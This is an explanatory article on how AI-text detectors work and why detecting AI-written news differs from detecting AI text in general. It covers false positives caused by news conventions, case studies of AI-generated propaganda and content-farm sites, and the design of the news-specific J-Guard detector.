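# Detecting AI-generated news articles, and how it differs from detecting AI text in general

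## How AI-text detectors work and how news articles are written

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. Teachers were among the first to use these tools, and publishers, online platforms and researchers who study the press now use them too. Most are general detectors, intended for any kind of writing. A few are news-specific detectors, trained on news or built with features drawn from journalism.

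A detector's accuracy on one kind of writing is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) report that one detector they trained on question-and-answer text labelled 43% of human-written news articles as AI-generated. The two studies used different detectors, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of news. Still, a tool that works on essays might fail on news reports, for reasons that depend on what detectors measure and how newsrooms produce text.

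### Statistical detectors

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To generate prose, a program repeatedly picks a token, mostly from among the likeliest, whereas people choose less likely words more often. A statistical detector runs a finished text through a language model and measures how likely each token was, given the ones before it. Researchers call this approach "zero-shot" because it requires no training on labelled AI texts.

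*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a tool that colours each word in a text by how highly a language model ranked it: green for the model's ten most likely choices, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for anything lower. In the paper's tests, words from outside the top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in human-written texts as in machine-written ones. The tests used GPT-2, which is far weaker than current language models, but newer statistical detectors rely on the same principle.

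Many of them condense the word probabilities into one number, the perplexity. For a text of L words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 have a perplexity of about 2.8, as if the model had faced 2.8 equally likely options at each step. If the last word had a probability of only 1/100, the figure would rise to about 6.3. Low perplexity counts as a sign of machine writing.

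Raw perplexity has a serious weakness: it can make AI text look human when the prompt is unusual, because the detector has only the text, not the prompt. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot asked for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The reply is unsurprising given the request, but without it, "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are a very unlikely pair, so the text looks human. The paper's detector, Binoculars, corrects for odd subjects by dividing the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one language model's predictions are to another at the same points in the text. Human text averages a ratio of around 1, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars caught it despite its high perplexity.

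Other detectors alter the text and measure how a language model's scores change. *DetectGPT* (2023) makes small changes to a passage and checks whether its probability falls. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compares the perplexity of a text with that of a shuffled copy. All of these methods depend on a language model's estimate of what is likely, so they may mistake formulaic human prose for AI text.

### Trained classifiers

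A trained classifier learns the difference between human and AI text from examples. Morloher and colleagues built one in the usual way. They started with RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English, and added a final layer that converts its output into a score between 0 and 1. They then trained it for three passes through a set of texts labelled "human" or "AI", adjusting the model's internal weights to reduce its errors. The classifier flags any text that scores above 0.5.

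A classifier learns whatever features separate the human-written examples from the machine-written ones, including accidental differences in how they were collected. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) showed this in a collection of Russian texts, where a baseline that had only each document's source, and none of its words, could typically separate human from machine text perfectly.

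The experiment on news shows how much training matters. Morloher and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same question-and-answer collection. The smaller one, DistilBERT, flagged only 1 of 1,199 human-written articles but caught only 46% of the AI-generated ones. RoBERTa caught nearly all the AI articles but also flagged 43% of the human ones. When they retrained RoBERTa on a more varied collection that included Reddit posts and web text, it again flagged only 1 human article but caught 48% of the AI ones. They attribute the missed articles to question-and-answer training, which teaches a classifier to recognize the marks of a helpful assistant, such as a polite opening or a tidy list, that a news report lacks. That is plausible for DistilBERT, but it does not explain why RoBERTa erred in the opposite direction after training on the same data. The test was also artificial. The human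 articles came from a collection of HuffPost headlines and links, the AI articles came from models told to write for a neighbourhood app, and the researchers cut both to about 150 words.

Whether a trained classifier or a statistical detector does better on news may depend on what the classifier was trained on. *DetectGPT* (2023) reports that trained classifiers match or beat its statistical method on the kind of text they were trained on, while statistical methods work without adjustment on new material such as German news. A classifier trained on a wide enough range of writing may avoid this trade-off, because less text will differ from its training data. Watermarking, in which a model's owner hides a signal in its output, requires the owner's cooperation, so it offers little help with an article of unknown origin.

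### Counting a detector's mistakes

Both kinds of detector give a text a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the detector flags the text. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 articles, 100 of them written by a language model.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-written | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

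- **Base rate:** the share of all the articles that are AI-generated, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Recall:** the share of AI-generated articles that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%.
- **False positive rate:** the share of human-written articles that the detector flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Each of those nine articles is a false positive.
- **Precision:** the share of flagged articles that really are AI-generated, here 90 of 99, or about 91%.

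Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If only 10 of the 1,000 articles were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 9 of them along with about 10 human-written ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

To measure a false positive rate, researchers need articles they know are human-written, so they usually use old ones. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) ran detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017 and counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors agreed. Like raising a single detector's threshold, this rule reduces false positives but may also reduce recall.

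AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate AI text from human text, independent of any threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors if its threshold is badly placed. Suppose a detector flags any text that scores above 40 out of 100. Human essays score between 5 and 25 and AI essays between 60 and 75, while human news reports score between 35 and 55 and AI reports between 80 and 95. The AUROC is 1 for both kinds of writing, but the detector will flag many of the human news reports.

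*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh text, reports that the detectors' ranking of texts carried over to new human writing, but their threshold did not. One freely downloadable classifier ranked texts worse than guessing would, with an AUROC of 0.292, and flagged 81.4% of human passages. Statistical detectors with thresholds set on Kazakh human writing kept their false positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4% but missed much of the machine text. Hans and colleagues argue for judging detectors by their recall at a very low false positive rate, because AUROC is often a poor guide to that recall.

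### How newsrooms produce an article

A conventional news report opens with a short paragraph, the lead, saying who did what, where and when. Details follow in decreasing order of importance, so that an editor can cut from the bottom. The fixed order narrows what can plausibly come next, so a human-written lead may look more predictable than the opening of an essay. But the facts in the lead make it less predictable, because a language model cannot predict the name of a new suspect or the size of last night's budget cut.

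Direct comparisons suggest that human news writing remains quite varied. Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, compared English news text with the output of six language models and found more varied sentence lengths and a richer vocabulary in the human writing. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, analysed the same texts, which were New York Times leads and versions the models wrote from the headline and first three words. The journalists used roughly twice as many different dictionary entries as any single model. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now.

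Many newsrooms also follow some or all of AP style, the Associated Press's rules for news writing. These rules remove choices that the writer would otherwise make, such as when to write a number in figures and how to abbreviate a title. Kirichenko argues that rigid briefs, editorial rules and platform templates all make human text more like what detectors associate with machines. Morloher and colleagues similarly attribute false positives on Wikipedia articles to the low "burstiness" of formal prose, which varies little from one sentence to the next.

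The evidence that this happens to edited news is weaker than the argument for it. Kirichenko had language models write Russian texts for the same 45 tasks under differently worded instructions, then scored the texts with four detection methods. The wording shifted the scores of all four, but three moved in one direction and the fourth in the other, so the results don't support a general rule about strict instructions. House style also does not seem to erase individual habits. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 12 New York Times writers and found that their grammar differed more from one writer to another than from a language model's, which resembled that of an average author. A journalist whose grammar is close to the average would therefore also be close to the model. AP style may even help detection, because departures from it can be a sign of machine writing. J-Guard, a detector built for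 news, uses this idea.

Quotations should make an article look more human, because speech is irregular, but only if a person produced the words. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles. They found one in the Calexico Chronicle that Pangram labelled human-written, although it contained an AI-generated quotation. Someone had probably given the quotation to the reporter.

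Names and figures are another possible clue. Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, had a language model rewrite 1,700 Danish news agency stories that journalists had already adapted for their own outlets. The model left out 25.4% of the names of people, places and organisations, compared with 11.8% for the journalists. It also dropped slightly more of the numbers. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, however, found that models used more numbers than journalists did. This may be because the model in the Danish study had a complete story whose numbers it could keep or drop, while the earlier models had only a headline and three words and had to supply the rest. A detector that treats specific detail as a mark of human writing is also easy to fool. Morloher and colleagues found that AI articles escaped detection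 when they contained invented names.

Much of what a newspaper prints was written elsewhere. Wire services such as the Associated Press distribute stories to many outlets. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes how wire staff edit a story, a local bureau may edit it again, and each newspaper may shorten it to fit the page. This editing may smooth out the reporter's writing habits, and it produces many near-identical versions of the story. If a detector wrongly flags one version, it is likely to wrongly flag the others. Automated local news sites also reprint wire stories, and *NELA-PS* (2024) counts 12,447 Associated Press articles that such sites copied. Whether a detector flags an article therefore doesn't show whether the site that carries it is honest.

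Reprinting is a problem for statistical detectors because the scoring model may have trained on the copies. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports on passages that GPT-2 had memorised. News was the largest category in two of three samples (88 of 191 passages and 31 of 140), but made up only 7 of 273 in the third. Memorised text looks machine-written to these detectors. Binoculars classified 3 of 11 famous human texts as machine-generated, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. A story published this morning cannot be in any model's training data, so exact memorisation mainly affects archived articles. Standard wording is a wider risk. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that models tend to predict template texts with many near-copies well, whether or not they trained on the particular copy. A new weather warning could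 therefore look predictable too.

Press releases are the other large source of borrowed text. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues), a study of domestic news in Britain's quality press in the mid-2000s, found that 60% of press articles came wholly or mainly from wire copy or public relations material. It could trace 19% wholly or mainly to public relations. Promotional formulas could make such articles look predictable even when people wrote every word. Press releases also increasingly contain AI text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that language models accounted for up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases by late 2024. A reporter who pastes in a paragraph from one of these releases may publish AI text without using a chatbot. Even if a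 detector correctly flagged that paragraph, an editor would be wrong to conclude that the reporter had used AI.

The web page around an article can also affect a detector's verdict. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that detectors with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate exceeded that rate on ordinary web pages. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that site templates triggered them rather than the prose. Kirichenko similarly found that removing the emphasis markers from a text, with no other change, switched a confident "machine" verdict to "human". Menus, captions and subscription notices left in a downloaded article could also change the verdict.

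### The kinds of machine-written news

News organisations automated some of their reports well before language models could write them. A program takes structured data, such as a baseball score or a company's quarterly results, selects a prewritten story pattern and fills in the names and numbers. The Associated Press has produced company earnings stories this way since 2014. That same year, the Los Angeles Times's Quakebot published a report on a California earthquake within three minutes of the shaking. People wrote the sentence patterns for these systems, which don't use a language model, so the reports are not the kind of AI-generated text that detectors are meant to identify.

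Researchers have sometimes grouped template-written news with text from language models. Gehrmann and colleagues included reports from Heliograf, the Washington Post's automated system for covering local sport and elections for governor, among their machine-written texts. Without the detection tool, the 35 students in their experiment accepted 68.6% of the Heliograf texts as real, compared with 51.4% of the GPT-2 texts. Readers evidently find template prose normal in a news report.

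Publishers have since started using language models for the same routine subjects, sometimes openly. Weather had the highest AI scores of any topic in the audit by Russell and colleagues. Pangram flagged 81% of the weather reports from Advance Publications, a newspaper owner that discloses its use of AI for them. A flag on such a report may be correct without exposing any undisclosed use of AI.

At the other extreme, newsbots are websites that present themselves as news outlets but are written mostly by AI, with little or no human oversight. The audit found one, the Argonaut, whose reporters were AI personas and whose articles Pangram labelled entirely AI-generated.

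Mixed authorship, where a person writes part of an article and a language model writes the rest, is a more common problem in ordinary newspapers. Pangram labelled 42.7% of the 17,059 articles it flagged in the audit "mixed", meaning that it classified some passages as human and others as AI. The label does not show whether a reporter drafted the story and a model polished it, or the reverse. It is also less reliable than an "AI" label. On the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels counted as AI use.

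## News sites written by machines and the misinformation they spread

Much of the work on detecting AI-written news grew out of concern about AI-generated news sites. A language model can write a plausible article for almost nothing, so one person can fill a site that looks like a newspaper. In *Sloperation Down*, Harrison Dupré reports that the maker of a fake local outlet, the South Florida Standard, said he needed a $10 domain name, some basic AI tools and less than 20 minutes to build such a site. Some owners of these sites want advertising income, and others want to spread propaganda.

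### NewsGuard's counts

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, published an early count of AI-generated news sites in May 2023. Its report, *Rise of the Newsbots*, identified 49 sites that used tools such as ChatGPT to produce cheap, unreliable content, according to The Verge's *AI is being used to generate whole spam sites*. NewsGuard's analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then used text classification to check that AI had written most or all of each site, according to *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. This method could find only sites whose operators had left chatbot phrases in their articles. MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation* gives a later count of 150 sites.

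By March 2026 the total had reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, which is NewsGuard's running tally, give four criteria that every site on the list must meet:

- There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes this content without significant human oversight. Chatbot error messages in numerous articles would count.
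- An average reader could assume that human journalists write the site.
- The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

NewsGuard now uses Pangram's detector to find candidate sites with a substantial amount of AI text, and analysts then confirm the results and remove false positives (NewsGuard, 2026). The announcement of this new tracking service does not say how many sites the analysts rejected, so the detector's precision in this job is unknown. It also lists only three criteria, omitting the one about human oversight, although the total number of sites is the same. That criterion matters because it separates a newsbot from a small newspaper whose staff edit AI drafts without telling readers.

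The rise from 49 to 3,006 sites reflects both real growth and changes in how NewsGuard searches and what it counts. NewsGuard first required a site to be "mostly or entirely" AI-written, but now a "substantial portion" is enough. It also now uses a detector, which can find sites that never published a stray chatbot phrase. NewsGuard puts current growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. A full year at that pace would have added at least 3,600 sites, more than the whole list, so the pace must be recent, and the new software may account for some of it. NewsGuard also sells the list to advertisers, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

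The true number of newsbots is probably higher than NewsGuard's count. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 in French alone and found that fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Similarly, Kate Knibbs, a reporter for WIRED, traced more than 2,000 revived media sites to one entrepreneur in Serbia (Online Journalism Awards, *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*). A count of sites can therefore make the number of people involved look much larger than it is.

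Most of the sites' money comes from automated advertising systems, which place advertisements without regard to a site's quality. One site on NewsGuard's list, News 24, falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. The story carried advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies. Another site, CitizenWatchReport, invented a claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media repeated it. NewsGuard links 358 of the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

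### AI articles on established sites in 2022 and 2023

Counts of newsbots miss the AI text that other news sites publish. In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) tried to measure how much of it appeared in English-language news from January 2022 to May 2023, which includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They built a news-specific detector by training DeBERTa, a language model related to RoBERTa, on about 33,000 human-written articles and 52,000 machine-written ones. The latter came from 19 language models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Grover, a model designed to write news. To make the detector harder to fool, they included copies in which another program had rewritten at least a quarter of the text or paraphrased all of it.

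At a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of 10,000 human-written articles from 2015. Hanley and Durumeric raised the threshold to 0.98, which lowered the false positive rate to 1%. The detector then caught 97.2% of the AI articles in their six main test sets, but when they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 real news articles, the detector caught only 63.9% of the rewrites. Many newsbots rewrite other outlets' stories, so 63.9% is probably the better estimate of the share of their articles the detector would catch.

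They then ran the detector on 15.46 million articles from 3,074 sites that earlier lists had labelled as mainstream or as sources of misinformation. The table shows the average share of a site's articles that the detector flagged.

| | January 2022 | May 2023 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,059 misinformation sites | 0.39% | 2.22% | 474% |
| 2,015 mainstream sites | 0.88% | 1.39% | 57.3% |

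Both January figures are below the detector's 1% false positive rate, so every flag from that month could be a mistake. Even if 1% of the articles were AI-generated, about half of the flags would be wrong. One flagged article was a Reuters report that the S&P 500 and Nasdaq had "added to losses", wording that a market reporter could easily have used.

The increase is better evidence than the starting level, because a constant error rate would not produce it. But the 474% figure is so high largely because the starting level was tiny, and the rise is less than two percentage points. Hanley and Durumeric also searched the articles for typical ChatGPT error messages. The number of articles containing them rose from almost none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. This supports the finding of an increase, although Forbes and the Daily Mail had the most such articles,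 and some of those may have been stories about ChatGPT that quoted it.

The increase varied with a site's traffic as well as its reliability. The flagged share rose by 2.13 percentage points among the least visited mainstream sites, compared with 0.70 points among the most visited misinformation sites. Immediately after ChatGPT's release, the share on misinformation sites jumped half a percentage point above its earlier trend, while mainstream sites as a group showed no significant jump. Business was the largest category of flagged articles on mainstream sites. On misinformation sites, flagged articles were more likely than human-written ones to cover health and science.

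These results are now mainly of historical interest. The detector's training data included nothing newer than GPT-3.5, and the study used existing lists of sites, so it largely missed misinformation sites founded after ChatGPT appeared. In the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, Pangram flagged about 9% of articles. The two studies used different detectors and covered different outlets, so the gap between 1.39% and 9% does not measure growth. It does suggest that AI text has become common enough in ordinary newspapers that AI text alone is a poor sign of a misinformation site.

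### DCWeekly, a propaganda site

A Russian influence operation ran DCWeekly.org, a site that posed as an American news outlet. The operators built it from a standard publishing template and invented its journalists. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023.

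Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied other outlets' articles almost word for word, mostly from the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They changed little except references to the original source. They then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers found no matches when they searched for the new wording, but they could often identify the original story because the facts, quotations and images were the same.

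Most of this material probably served to make the site look like a real newspaper. The operators mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, and so did members of the US Congress.

Leftover notes from the language model revealed the use of AI. On the first day of the change, one article carried a note that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". Other notes contained the operators' instructions, such as to take a cynical tone about NATO or favour Republicans over Democrats. The model had also scored stories for importance, giving 75 to a Fox News report about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, so the operators were probably using it to choose stories as well as rewrite them.

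After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time. They also report that coverage became broader, based partly on a rise in average topic entropy from 0.29 to 0.45. This entropy measures how evenly each article is spread over a set of topics, so the rise shows that articles mixed more topics on average, but not that the site as a whole covered more. The operators also drew on a wider range of outlets, which is more direct evidence of broader coverage.

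The extra volume did not make the articles noticeably less convincing. In a survey, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both kinds increased agreement with the article's main claim by similar amounts, and participants found the site about equally credible. The survey used only 20 articles, so it could have missed a modest difference.

DCWeekly was already a propaganda site before 20 September, but an AI-text detector would have been little help against it then, because its operators had not yet adopted AI and mostly copied articles. After that date, a detector might have flagged the background stories that AI had rewritten but missed the invented stories, if people wrote those.

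### Brown Brothers Media, a commercial network

Brown Brothers Media made its money from readers rather than propaganda. The company says three brothers from Melbourne founded it in 2020 to combine the websites they had each built. Its early sites included Ideapod and Hack Spirit, a personal development site. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that the company bought more sites as it automated more of its writing.

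The technology site Futurism exposed the network in September 2026. According to Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, the company bought publications that already had a reputation in some field, such as space or business. It then filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month across the network, to draw readers from Google. Former insiders told the reporters that the company had dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024. The output included plagiarism, fabricated reporting and invented first-hand accounts.

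The fake experts at Space Daily, a site more than three decades old, were easy to check. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, looked into two of the site's authors. Space Daily presented "Dr. Katherine Chen" as a former engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and "Dr. James Whitfield" as a researcher at the European Space Agency. The European agency had no record of Whitfield working there, and Futurism concluded that neither person existed.

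The articles themselves also contained clues. *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mishaps in the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026), notes a Space Daily article from April 2026 that began "Now I have all the verified sources I need." Some authors who appeared to be real people published an implausible number of stories each week, and details about their lives did not match between stories. The network also ran personal essays under collective bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team".

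The company admitted that before May 2026 it had used bylines that did not belong to real people, some with false credentials. It said that AI now helps with research and drafting and that human editors approve every article, but Futurism reported that its sites still seemed to publish entirely AI-generated work. A detector could not settle this dispute because it can't show whether an editor checked the text. Tangermann reports that the company deleted large numbers of articles after Futurism began asking questions. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that it had stopped publishing, at least temporarily, by 30 September.

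### How investigators catch these sites

A leftover chatbot message is close to proof that someone used AI on an article, but it is weak evidence of what kind of outlet published it. Tobitt lists similar slips at the Telegraph, Marie Claire Australia and the Facebook page of Bristol Live, a British regional outlet. Marie Claire's publisher said that its reporter had used AI to refine some wording, which its rules allow. Operators can find and delete these messages with a simple search, so checking for them will identify fewer sites as operators become more careful.

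Invented staff are stronger evidence against a whole site. Science Feedback, in *Slay News' Frank Bergman isn't a real person*, searched for the four named writers of a misinformation site and found nobody who matched their photographs. When it overlaid the portraits, the eyes lined up, a common sign of AI-generated faces. The Argonaut, the newspaper staffed by AI personas, would fail the same kind of check. A single fake author is weaker evidence because the outlet may have been deceived. Tobitt describes how the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a nonexistent contributor and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match.

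A high volume of output is weak evidence that a site is machine-written, because a newspaper that reprints wire stories normally publishes dozens of articles a day. The evidence is stronger when one person appears to write more original articles than anyone could report, as happened at Brown Brothers Media.

Detectors can help when investigators run them on a site's whole archive. *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an investigation of The Wire by Acutus. Someone became suspicious of an email from one of the site's supposed reporters and passed it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI safety organisation The Midas Project. Johnston checked the email with a detector, then investigated the site. A scan of all 94 articles labelled 69% as entirely machine-generated and 28% as partly so. The site's publicly accessible code then revealed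 an automated system that drafted stories, reviewed them and sent bots to collect quotations.

The scan labelled about 65 of the 94 articles as entirely AI-generated, which is much stronger evidence than a flag on one article. If people had written all 94, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be expected to flag about one. This reasoning assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, but a site's template or house style can cause the same mistake many times.

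Hanley and Durumeric found that in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, the site with the highest share of flagged articles was OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in American politics, at 42.5%. Those articles may have been automated summaries of data or human reports with repetitive wording, and the flags alone can't distinguish the two. The case against The Wire by Acutus is stronger because the site's own code confirmed the detector's result.

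It therefore makes sense to judge the site as well as the article, using evidence about its staff, its output and the sources of its stories. But a verdict on a site does not apply to everything it has published. Space Daily had been running for decades before Brown Brothers Media bought it, so a warning about the whole site would also cover its older, human-written work.

### How many people these sites reach

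Some AI-written sites appear to have had very large audiences. BNN Breaking claimed 10 million monthly visitors before it closed, and the Washington Post, Politico and the Guardian linked to its stories, according to a New York Times investigation that The Click quotes in *The Rise and Fall of BNN Breaking* (2024). Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million page views a month in 2025. Futurism estimated about 10 million a month for Space Daily alone. The A.V. Club reports in *Read This* that, by Futurism's comparison, the network had more page views than the American public broadcaster NPR and nearly as many as the Washington Post.

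Google supplied much of this audience. Most of Brown Brothers Media's traffic seemed to come from Google, and its articles often appeared at the top of Google News's personalised "For You" page. The French sites Manach identified try to appear in Google Discover, which recommends articles to people who have not searched for them. A site with no loyal readers can reach millions of people this way, but it can lose them if Google changes its rankings.

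BNN Breaking and Brown Brothers Media reported these totals themselves, and one visitor can account for many page views. Traffic to lifestyle and space stories also does not show how many people saw political misinformation.

Some evidence also suggests that readers paid less attention to AI articles. Hanley and Durumeric studied 254,302 news articles shared on Reddit between January 2022 and March 2023. Their detector flagged 3,428 articles from mainstream sites and 209 from misinformation sites as AI-generated. Flagged articles drew five to six fewer comments on average than other articles from the same site. The AI text of that period was weaker than today's, and many of the mainstream articles were routine market reports, which may not invite much discussion. Still, the results show that the number of AI articles can rise sharply without a similar rise in attention.

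Some observers think the threat from these sites is overstated. Plagiarism Today, in *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), discusses a site that embarrassed the organisations it was meant to promote, and argues that AI-generated images and videos on social media are more effective propaganda. The article gives no audience data to support this. The two channels can also work together. DCWeekly's yacht story spread through social media, but the site made it look as if it had come from a newspaper. A propaganda site's direct visitor count may therefore greatly understate how many people encounter its false stories.

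## The case for a detector built for news

Some researchers think general detectors are the wrong tool for finding newsbots and that news needs its own detector. *J-Guard* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case for this, and presents a news-specific detector built by journalists, computer scientists and communication scholars at Arizona State University. They argue that a general detector may mistake the standard form and house style of news reports for signs of machine writing, which could damage an honest reporter's reputation. A language model can imitate news but may miss conventions that a newsroom applies to every article, so a detector that measures those conventions could be better at telling human and machine-written news apart.

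### Evidence that news is different

Kumarage and colleagues assumed that general detectors misread news, and later work gives this some support. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) found that one trained classifier flagged 33.5% of New York Times articles as AI-generated at its default threshold, but only 0.8% in a run with a threshold chosen to catch 90% of AI text. According to Smirnov, trained classifiers respond mainly to how predictable a text is, and polished prose is predictable. The classifier also flagged 70% of formal student essays at its default threshold. The problem therefore seems to affect formal writing in general, and a better threshold may remove most of it for news. However, Smirnov's training data included New York Times text, so the classifier might do worse on articles from a newspaper it wasn't trained on.

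There is better evidence that language models imitate news imperfectly. Johansen and Baumann told three models to write in the usual style of a named Danish outlet. The models' articles still had a more positive tone than journalists' articles and contained fewer names and numbers, by a third to a half of a standard deviation. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues found more joy and less fear and disgust in model-written text than in the New York Times. In the local news that Morloher and colleagues tested, vague phrases such as "A recent study suggests" pushed a classifier towards labelling the text AI-written.

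Readers don't seem to notice these differences. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about news texts and could not reliably tell which were machine-written. Software may therefore be able to detect differences that readers miss. But J-Guard's added features don't measure names, tone or vagueness, because these are not matters of AP style.

### How J-Guard works

J-Guard is an ordinary trained classifier with a second source of information. It splits an article into tokens, keeps at most 512 of them and runs them through RoBERTa, whose output includes a list of 768 numbers that summarises the text. An ordinary classifier would use only that summary to classify the article.

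A separate program measures the article's style. Its features fall into three groups:

- Organisation and grammar: the average number of words per sentence and sentences per paragraph, the number of words in the first sentence and first paragraph, and the average number of passive and past-tense sentences per paragraph.
- Punctuation: the average number of exclamation marks, number signs, apostrophes and Oxford commas per paragraph. An Oxford comma is the one before "and" in a list, which AP style usually omits.
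- Breaches of AP format: the number of dates, times and numbers that break the rules. AP style calls for "Dec. 12", "10 p.m." and "two", for example, instead of "December 12", "10 PM" and "2".

Kumarage and colleagues count 14 features but describe only 13. The fourteenth may be a second apostrophe count that appears in one of their charts.

Some of these features are small averages and others are large counts, so J-Guard normalises them. It divides each one by the length of the whole list, in the geometric sense:

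Jᵢ = fᵢ / √(f₁² + f₂² + … + f₁₄²),

where fᵢ is the raw value of a feature and Jᵢ is its normalised value.

J-Guard then joins the 14 style features to RoBERTa's 768-number summary. The 14 might have little effect on a classifier that took all 782 numbers directly, because the summary is so much longer. J-Guard therefore normalises the joined list and passes it through a network called the "guidance head", which expands it to 1,024 numbers and then condenses it to 256. The expansion gives the network more capacity to learn how the style features relate to RoBERTa's summary. A final network reduces the 256 numbers to 32 and then to two scores, one for "human" and one for "AI". All of these networks, including RoBERTa, are trained together.

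### Two openings scored by hand

The following openings are invented. The first follows AP style:

> The Millbrook school board voted Tuesday to close two elementary schools.
>
> The vote came at 10 p.m. after parents spoke for three hours. Both schools will close June 12.

The second breaks several of its rules:

> In a move affecting students, teachers, and parents, the Millbrook school board has approved a plan to close 2 elementary schools. The decision was announced at 10 PM on December 12. It marks a difficult moment for many families.

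J-Guard counts a token as a word only if it contains a letter, so "10" does not count. The first opening has sentences of 11, 11 and 5 words, which average 9. The second has sentences of 20, 8 and 8 words, which average 12.

| Feature | First opening | Second opening |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 9 | 12 |
| Sentences per paragraph | 1.5 | 3 |
| Words in first sentence | 11 | 20 |
| Words in first paragraph | 11 | 36 |
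| Passive sentences per paragraph | 0 | 1 |
| Past-tense sentences per paragraph | 1 | 2 |
| Oxford commas per paragraph | 0 | 1 |
| Date, time and number breaches | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The other punctuation counts are zero for both. J-Guard's rule accepts any past participle, so it counts "has approved" as past tense even though the verb is not in the simple past.

For the 13 features the paper describes, the lists have lengths of about 18.1 and 43.1. After normalising by these lengths, the second opening's first-paragraph count is 36/43.1, or 0.84, while each breach of AP format is 1/43.1, or 0.02. Large counts therefore dominate as much as before. The method can also reverse a comparison. The second opening has longer sentences, but its normalised sentence length is 0.28, compared with 0.50 for the first, because its long first paragraph inflates the divisor. The network could learn to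 compensate, but the normalisation makes its task harder.

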